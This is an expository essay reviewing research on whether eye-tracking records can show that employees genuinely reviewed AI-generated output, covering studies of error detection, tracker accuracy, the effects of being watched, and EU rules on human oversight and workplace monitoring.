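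Task duration is also probably a weaker predictor of who catches errors than it appears. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 on the others, but the longer figure includes the time they spent repairing the defect. Long durations are also hard to interpret unless the task is known. Participants caught the billing defect most often (75 per cent) and spent the least time on that task, 6.1 minutes on average. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task about class times, where only one person in 12 caught the defect.

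An ordinary keyboard log separated the outcomes fairly well. Participants went without typing for 62 per cent of the time on resolved tasks and 43 per cent on unresolved ones. The researchers suggest participants may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during these pauses. One would hope to see such activity with an eye tracker, but the company could detect the pauses without one.

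### How much a check should change the estimate

The counts from the experiment also show how much one can learn from what reviewers do. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. Here it is the share of successful reviews that include a certain action, divided by the share of unsuccessful reviews that include it. Multiplying the odds of success by this ratio gives the new odds:

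new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Participants resolved a silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They made some extra check in all 28 of those tasks, but also in 37 of the 43 unsuccessful ones, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Knowing that someone made an extra check raises the estimated chance of success from 39 to 43 per cent.

Evidence that could reveal the defect is far more informative. Participants produced it in 26 of the 28 successful tasks and nine of the 43 unsuccessful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. Given such evidence, the chance of success rises to 74 per cent (odds of 26 to 9).

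The absence of this evidence is even more informative, as when Amir did not open the contract. Participants resolved only two (6 per cent) of the 36 defects for which they had not produced such evidence.

The researchers calculated these ratios from messages, test runs and edits rather than from gaze, and used the video only when an action was unclear. They also had to know what the defect was to judge whether a test could reveal it. In ordinary work a company doesn't know the defect, and in a test with seeded errors it will learn directly whether the reviewer caught the error. Knowing where the review failed would still help the company decide what to teach. With a contract summary, it can at least identify in advance which clause would confirm or refute each claim, even if it doesn't know which claim is wrong.

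### Predicting who judges AI advice correctly

Short factual questions let researchers collect more judgements from each person. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to use a passage of evidence to decide whether each of 12 claims was true. Four claims came with correct AI advice, four with incorrect advice and four with none.

People judged 82 per cent of the claims correctly with incorrect advice, 77 per cent with correct advice and 78 per cent with none, differences that chance could explain. But on average they looked at the evidence more when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct.

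Sun and colleagues also trained programs to predict from gaze whether a person would judge a claim correctly, and tested them on people whose data had not been used in training. Most of the programs were right about 79 per cent of the time. But people judged about 79 per cent of the claims correctly, so always predicting a correct judgement would have been right just as often. These figures therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that eye tracking carries "robust information" about whether a decision is correct.

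The ranking score that Lee and colleagues used for LEXIC is a fairer measure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the gaze programs scored between 0.49 and 0.62. Programs that used only questionnaire answers, on topics such as age, experience with AI and trust in technology, scored between 0.58 and 0.64.

For the claims with incorrect advice, which are closest to a review of faulty AI output, the gaze scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, similar to the scores for predicting comprehension. These scores don't rule out a weak signal, but Sun and colleagues could have learned about as much by asking people a few questions before the experiment.

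### Gaze on the error and gaze on the source

Sun and colleagues measured gaze on large regions, such as the entire passage of evidence. An older study, on image alignment for surgery, took more account of where the errors were. In some operations, software aligns a three-dimensional scan made beforehand with an X-ray taken during surgery. The true position is unknown at that point, so a person has to judge whether the alignment is wrong, because it can't be checked automatically.

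In 2024, Cho, Taylor and Unberath, in *Misjudging the Machine*, recorded the gaze of people judging simulated alignments. They divided each image into patches and gave more weight to patches where the two pictures matched badly. Each person's score was

weighted fixations = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

where *f* is the number of fixations on a patch and *w* is its weight. People with higher scores made smaller mistakes in judging how far the alignment was off. Going from the lowest score to the highest, the mistake shrank by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*p* = 0.016), and a similar score based on fixation time gave almost the same result. Two general measures, of how widely people's gaze spread and how it moved between patches, had no significant relationship with their mistakes.

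That contrast fits the idea that an analyst should measure gaze on the error instead of general gaze rates. But the score also rises when people look for longer. Suppose a badly matched patch has a weight of 0.9 and a well-matched one 0.3. Someone who fixates four times on the bad patch and never on the good one scores 3.6. Someone who fixates twice on the bad patch and eight times on the good one scores 4.2, despite looking at the mismatch half as often. The result may therefore mean only that people who took longer judged better. Cho and colleagues also excluded 12 of their 22 participants after gaze tracking failed, often because people moved or wore glasses.

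Research on code has the same difficulty. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites a 2017 study in which people who fixated longer on faulty code tended to find more faults. But people who have spotted a fault will naturally keep looking at it while they work out what is wrong, so catching the error may have caused some of the extra gaze.

The evidence for gaze on sources is more encouraging. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, gave 96 students a workplace problem about the rules for returning online purchases or complaining about them. One group could use only a chatbot, another only web search, and the third both. The researchers told all the students to check their information. The students then solved a similar problem with the same tools.

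Students who had only the chatbot spent 11.8 per cent of their fixation time on information about sources, such as links, publishers and dates, compared with 22.7 per cent for those with only web search and 27.9 per cent for those with both. The group with both also scored highest on the second problem, with 87 points, compared with 82 for web search and 77 for the chatbot.

The groups differed partly because of what was on their screens, since the chatbot displayed fewer sources. But students who looked more at source information scored higher even when the model controlled for their group, how often they clicked on sources and their attempts to compare sources. An extra 10.9 percentage points of fixation time (one standard deviation) went with a score about 2.5 points higher. The number of clicks did not reliably predict the score once the model included the other measures. A company would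 buy an eye tracker to distinguish looking at a source from opening it, and here looking seems to have been more informative.

Raters marked each answer for accuracy, completeness, the quality of its sources and how well the student had applied what they learned, so the score was not a count of errors caught. A student who looked at more sources was more likely to earn marks for good sources, whether or not they had noticed anything wrong. Ma and colleagues say that gaze measures alone cannot establish that students understood the evidence.

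### Longer looks at AI output

Other recent studies show what attracts reviewers' attention but not whether they catch more errors. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software professionals to review four Python files. Some sections carried a label attributing them to an AI tool, along with the instruction the tool had supposedly received. People had written all the code, and each section carried the label for only some participants.

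Participants fixated for longer on the labelled code, especially when it was complex. For one section of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 per cent. Their average saccade length did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, and conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough. I am not convinced that saccade length can show this. In the experiment with the coding agent, shorter saccades were reliably associated with success when the researchers compared different people, but not when they compared each person with themselves.

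The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure who found them. Participants could have spent the extra 15 seconds checking carefully, or hesitating over code they had been told to distrust. Seven of them treated the AI tool's instruction as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to compare them. This is a sensible way to find code that doesn't do what someone asked for, but it can't reveal a mistake in the instruction itself.

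Frequently returning to AI output can be a sign of overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) analysed mouse and keyboard activity while people used chatbot answers containing planted misinformation. People who relied too much on the answers frequently went back to them throughout the task, while those who relied on them less tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the answer and then work more independently. A rule that rewarded employees for repeatedly looking at the AI summary could therefore favour those who copy from it.

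Most studies of ordinary chatbot and search use have not tested whether gaze predicts who catches errors. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found that 24 people read chatbot answers differently depending on whether they preferred them, but people can prefer a wrong answer. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) found that people searching the web engaged more with AI-generated content than with ordinary links. Errors in that content therefore matter more, but the finding doesn't show who notices them.

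There seem to be no gaze studies yet of people checking AI-written mathematics. The closest evidence is Inglis and Alcock's comparison of how mathematicians and undergraduates read purported proofs.

### What a decisive study would record

A study that settled the question would measure reviewers' gaze on the error, on the source passage that contradicts it, and as it moves between the two. In the contract example, these are the summary's line about the notice period and clause 14. The lines of text would need to be far enough apart that the tracker's error is smaller than the gap between them. In *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (2026), the lines were about a centimetre apart, so the tracker's error of 0.7 degrees came to 0.6 of a line.

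The researchers would also have to separate looking that leads to a discovery from looking that follows it. They could ask reviewers to press a key as soon as they suspected an error, then discard the gaze data recorded after the keypress. But reviewers who miss an error never press the key, so their recordings would be longer and contain more chances to look at clause 14. One solution is to compare, at each second, only the reviewers who have not yet pressed the key, and test whether those who have already looked at both places are more likely to press it next.

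A study needs many different errors as much as it needs many reviewers. Catch rates for the six silent defects in the programming experiment ran from 8 to 75 per cent, so a different six could have produced quite different results. A study with 60 errors and 200 reviewers, each of whom saw ten of the errors, would produce 2,000 reviews of faulty summaries, or about 33 per error. Researchers could then test whether a rule for predicting catches from gaze, developed on some reviewers and errors, also held for others.

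The errors should be rare, which makes the study long. In the programming experiment, four of the six tasks contained some kind of fault. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that people check more when they have just seen the AI system fail. If one summary in ten were faulty, each of the 200 reviewers would have to read 100 summaries. At five minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours of eye tracking.

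The result could be reported as a likelihood ratio for gaze. Suppose reviewers caught 800 of the 2,000 errors. They had looked at both the error and its source in 760 of the 800 reviews that caught the error and in 480 of the 1,200 that missed it. The ratio would be (760/800) / (480/1,200), or about 2.4. Reviewers would have caught 40 per cent of the errors overall, 61 per cent when they looked at both places and 5 per cent when they did not.

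These figures are invented. Even a real ratio of 2.4 would not by itself justify buying eye trackers, because the researchers would also have to calculate the ratio for reviewers who just had the page with clause 14 open. If that ratio were 2.2, the company could get most of the benefit from its document viewer.

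## Whether workplaces could use gaze records as proof of review

Even if a large study found that reviewers who look at both the summary and clause 14 catch far more errors, a company might not be able to rely on the same measure in daily work. Its employees would sit at ordinary desks, some wearing glasses, and they would know their approvals depended on where they looked. The company would also have to comply with employment and data protection law.

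### How many lines a tracker can be off by

At 60 cm from the screen, an error of 1.5 degrees is about 1.6 cm, or three lines of ordinary type. But some of the error is usually horizontal. If all directions are equally likely, the vertical part averages 2/π (64 per cent) of the distance, or about two lines.

Recent tests put most devices in this range or above it. The best results come from laboratory trackers used with a chin and forehead rest. Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues (2026), in *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading*, report an average error of 0.46 degrees for one such tracker. Alecka, Serpa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon*, tested a screen-based tracker and a pair of tracking glasses on 46 young adults, also with their heads held still. The average error was 1.23 degrees for the screen-based tracker and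 1.41 for the glasses, well above what manufacturers typically promise. On a white background, which most documents have, the glasses were slightly more accurate than the screen-based tracker (1.20 degrees compared with 1.35).

Webcams are cheaper because most employees already have one. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested a webcam tracker called Chiasm on 505 people using their own computers, and a free program called WebGazer on another 101. They co-founded the company that makes Chiasm, so independent researchers need to repeat the comparison.

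The table converts these errors into centimetres at a distance of 60 cm, except for the webcams, whose errors the researchers measured in centimetres. The last two columns are rough estimates of how often each tracker would assign a look to the correct line or eight-line paragraph when a person looks at the middle of it.

| Tracker | Average error | Right line | Right paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
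| Laboratory tracker, head supported | 0.5 cm | 48% | almost 100% |
| Screen-based tracker, head supported | 1.3 cm | 19% | 95% |
| Tracking glasses, head supported | 1.5 cm | 17% | 91% |
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.4 cm | 10% | 71% |
| Chiasm, after a three-minute game | 3.8 cm | 7% | 49% |
| WebGazer, just after calibration | 4.5 cm | 6% | 42% |
| WebGazer, after the same game | 6.2 cm | 4% | 31% |

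The estimates assume that errors follow a normal curve with the same spread in every direction. The vertical spread σ is then the average error divided by 1.25, and the chance of landing in a region of height *h* is

2Φ(*h*/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. For the glasses, σ is about 1.18 cm, so a line half a centimetre high gives 2Φ(0.21) − 1, or 17 per cent.

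Combining many fixations reduces random scatter, but not the steady offset caused by poor calibration. If someone reads a page line by line, software can sometimes correct the offset by matching the sweeps of their eyes to the lines of text. A quick look at clause 14 involves too few eye movements for this to work.

None of these devices can identify which word a reviewer is looking at in ordinary type. A laboratory tracker comes closest to identifying the line, but it still assigns about half of looks at a line to a different line. Screen-based trackers and glasses can support a claim that the reviewer looked at a particular paragraph. A webcam can at best support a claim that they looked at a large part of the screen, such as the half that displays the contract. According to Serrano-Carot and colleagues' review of earlier work, experiments with WebGazer have tended to succeed when the areas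 of interest were that large.

Larger type helps, but it would have to be impractically large. WebGazer's developers reported an error of 4.17 degrees. Serrano-Carot and colleagues calculate that this is more than 12 letters wide in 20-point type, which is wider than the phrase "30 days". To match a laboratory tracker's accuracy in letters, WebGazer would need each letter to be 3 degrees wide, and a large screen would fit about 18 of them on a line.

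In one experiment, 42 people read sentences in very large type while a laboratory tracker and a webcam both recorded their eye movements. Both devices recorded longer average looks at rare words than at common ones, so webcams can be useful for research on groups. But the webcam recorded readers skipping more than half of the target words on first reading, compared with about 20 per cent on the laboratory tracker. An employer relying on the webcam's record could therefore accuse a careful reader of skimming.

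### Drift, spectacles and missing data

Chiasm's average error rose from 2.4 to 3.2 cm in a second test straight after the first, then to 3.8 cm after a game that encouraged people to move their heads, as they would during a normal working day. Belopolsky and Perdreau suggest that the targets in the second test held people's attention less well because they did not pulsate. If so, part of the first increase came from people looking slightly off target, and the tracker's own error was smaller than the later figures.

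About 9 per cent of participants could not get their average error below 3 cm in up to three calibration attempts. At that rate, a company with 200 reviewers would have about 18 who could not.

The average error was also larger for people who wore glasses, at 4.95 cm after the game, compared with 3.73 cm for everyone else. Only 42 of the 505 participants wore glasses, and some studies exclude such people, which makes the technology look more accurate than it would be in an office. If a company used the same threshold for everyone, it would probably send back sound reviews more often when the employee wore glasses.

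Trackers also lose data. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) discarded 16.4 per cent of its WebGazer estimates because they fell outside the picture people were viewing. In *Distribution of Globe Excursions Within the Orbits Monitored by Eye Tracking Glasses*, tracking glasses lost one wearer's gaze 25 degrees below straight ahead, when the upper eyelid partly covered the pupil. A reviewer reading a paper copy of the contract on the desk might look down that far.

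Some gaps in gaze records depend on the user. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) cites research in which most data loss came from people not following instructions and from poor samples, rather than from whether they were at home or in a laboratory. An employer would have to decide whether the tracker or the employee caused a missing minute, often without a way to find out.

### How people behave when they know they are tracked

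People sometimes look at different things when they know someone is recording their gaze. Nasiopoulos, Risko and colleagues (2014), in *Wearable computing*, left 82 volunteers alone for a minute in a room with a swimsuit calendar, while a hidden camera recorded whether they looked at it. Of those without an eye tracker, 85 per cent looked, compared with 45 per cent of those who had just put one on. Among people who had already worn the tracker for a five-minute task, 80 per cent looked, but only 45 per cent did if the researchers recalibrated the tracker after that task.

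The effect therefore seems to fade quickly and return when something reminds people of the tracker. This is awkward for a workplace, because frequent recalibration would keep the record accurate but also remind employees that the company was recording their gaze.

Being watched may affect how people read a contract less than it affects how they look at a swimsuit calendar. In *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* (2019), Wong and Stephen told some of their 63 student participants that an eye tracker was on and others that it was off, but recorded everyone. Students who thought it was on looked less at people's bodies in videos, but looked at objects such as a bouncing ball much as the others did. The two groups later recognised faces about equally well (86 and 85 per cent correct).

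Neither experiment rewarded people for looking in a particular place, as the coverage rule would. Experiments on visual search come closer to testing the rule. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, marked the areas people had already searched to show them what was left, but this did not help them. In one experiment in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people had to look at each area to clear a translucent mask from it. They took much longer and were no more accurate. These results give little reason to assume that making people look leads to better checking, although searching a picture is different from comparing two documents, and some employees who are made to open the contract will notice the 90 days.

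A requirement would also make gaze records more complete but less useful for judging which reviews to trust. In the invented example from the decisive study, reviewers looked at both the error and its source in 95 per cent of the reviews that caught the error and 40 per cent of those that missed it, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Suppose a new rule raises these figures to 100 and 90 per cent without helping anyone catch more errors. The ratio falls to 1.1, and reviewers catch the error in 43 per cent of the reviews that include both looks, down from 61 per cent.

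### What a record of the final review would miss

Much of the work of overseeing an AI system can happen before there is anything to review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervised AI agents. The developers described four kinds of work:

- They set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete.
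- They planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into parts small enough to test separately.
- They occasionally watched the agent work and stopped it if something looked wrong.
- They reviewed the result.

A gaze record of the final review covers only the last of these. In the purchasing department, an employee could tell the AI system to quote the relevant clause beside every figure in its summary. That instruction might prevent more errors than reading the finished page slowly, but it would shorten the final review, and the employee would get no credit for it under a coverage rule.

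The developers also took shortcuts in their final reviews. Some judged the agent's work by the plan it had proposed, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit," so his gaze record might have shown complete coverage.

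By contrast, a developer who relies on good tests may look at very little code and still catch a fault. Whether that is careless depends on how good the tests are, which a gaze record of the code would not show. Developers who sent code back for correction felt they had to review all of it again, because the agent might have changed other parts, so a company would need a separate record for each version.

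These are the developers' own accounts, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Larger tasks may make early planning more important, but they leave more to review at the end.

In *Looking Together ≠ Seeing the Same Thing* (2024), experienced surgeons said that gaze could indicate only a small part of a trainee's competence. The paper recommends checking gaze measures against established ratings of surgical skill before relying on them. A company could similarly check its reviewers' gaze records against how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

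### What the law requires of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, but would not normally include one that summarises supply contracts. The developer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

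These duties are not yet in force. An amendment adopted in 2026 moved the deadline for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duties themselves did not change. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

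Article 14 does not require proof that a reviewer read the output. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The system's log must identify these people, but the law does not require a record of what they looked at.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can't avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve" on every automated rejection of a job applicant. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider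 all the relevant data.

Of these rules, that last condition comes closest to requiring the reviewer to read something. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage, but in an assessment of the whole process, not for each decision. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes the test explicit. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies as meaningful.

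Organisations must still be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR. They could use training records, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers overturn, or a second review of a sample of cases. Gaze records could add to this evidence, but they could also count against the organisation. If they showed that the reviewer had never looked at an application, the rejected applicant could use them to argue that the AI system had made the decision alone.

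### Tracking the eyes of employees

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Recording which clause someone looked at does not by itself break this rule. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices discuss a similar case, in which a school or university uses eye tracking during an online exam to see where students are looking. The guidelines say this is allowed, but the ban would apply if the system also detected anxiety or emotional arousal.

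A company could therefore record how long a reviewer looked at clause 14, but could not use AI to infer from darting eyes that the reviewer was panicking. Software that detects mind wandering is harder to classify. A lapse of attention is not obviously an emotion, but the guidelines treat using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited.

The Act also lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. If a company used AI to score its reviewers by their gaze, the scoring system would probably need human oversight of its own from December 2027. The company would also have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

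Gaze data can reveal more than an employer needs to know. In the German reading experiment, a program identified students from their eye movements far better than it predicted their comprehension. *EyeSpy* (2026) cites research linking gaze to personality, cognitive impairment and social anxiety. These group-level links don't necessarily let anyone diagnose an individual employee, but a company that keeps raw recordings could try later. Glasses that film the wearer's surroundings can also record private information directly. In *Eye contact avoidance in crowds*, some participants unlocked their phones and sent text messages in full view of the camera.

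Employers in the EU usually can't rely on employees' consent to track their gaze. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse freely because their employer has power over them. A company would normally need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. It would have to show that the tracking was necessary, which is difficult if a log of opened pages or a short question about the text would serve nearly as well.

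### Records that only the reviewer sees

Supporters of recording gaze can respond by limiting what the system stores and who sees it. The software would process the images on the employee's own computer, record only which paragraphs they looked at and show the results to nobody else. GAZEAIDE already does some of this. It stores recordings locally by default and keeps neither camera video nor a continuous stream of raw gaze during a task. After calibration, it compares the vertical error with the height of a line, which a company could use to turn the tool off for people it can't track well. However, Albarazi and colleagues warn that the recordings may contain sensitive code and conversations.

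An experiment with 36 readers offers some support for private feedback. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant a record of where each reader had looked in a short passage, and the assistant then talked to the reader about the parts they might have found difficult. Readers answered 96 per cent of factual recall questions correctly after these conversations, compared with 89 per cent after talking to an assistant that had only the text. Their scores on tests of definitions and deeper understanding did not reliably improve.

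The assistant also misinterpreted some behaviour. One participant complained that it took rereading as a sign of difficulty, when "those were the parts I understood the best." Another had skimmed a passage because he already knew the topic. Readers can correct such mistakes in conversation, but a manager who found the same analysis in an employee's file would have no reason to doubt it.

In pilot sessions, interruptions during reading frustrated people even when the assistant had correctly identified a difficulty. For Amir, who approved the summary without looking at the contract, the best time for a reminder would be when he clicks "approve". It could say that the tracker recorded no look at clause 14, and let him open the clause or dismiss the reminder. Dan, who knows the notice period by heart, could dismiss it immediately.

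But a record that only Amir can see, and he can delete, proves nothing to his employer or an auditor. The company could collect totals for the whole department and find, for example, that reviewers look at the source clause in only 45% of reviews. It could then display each clause beside the sentence that summarises it. To prove that one person had checked one clause, the company would have to keep that person's record and give up the main privacy protection.
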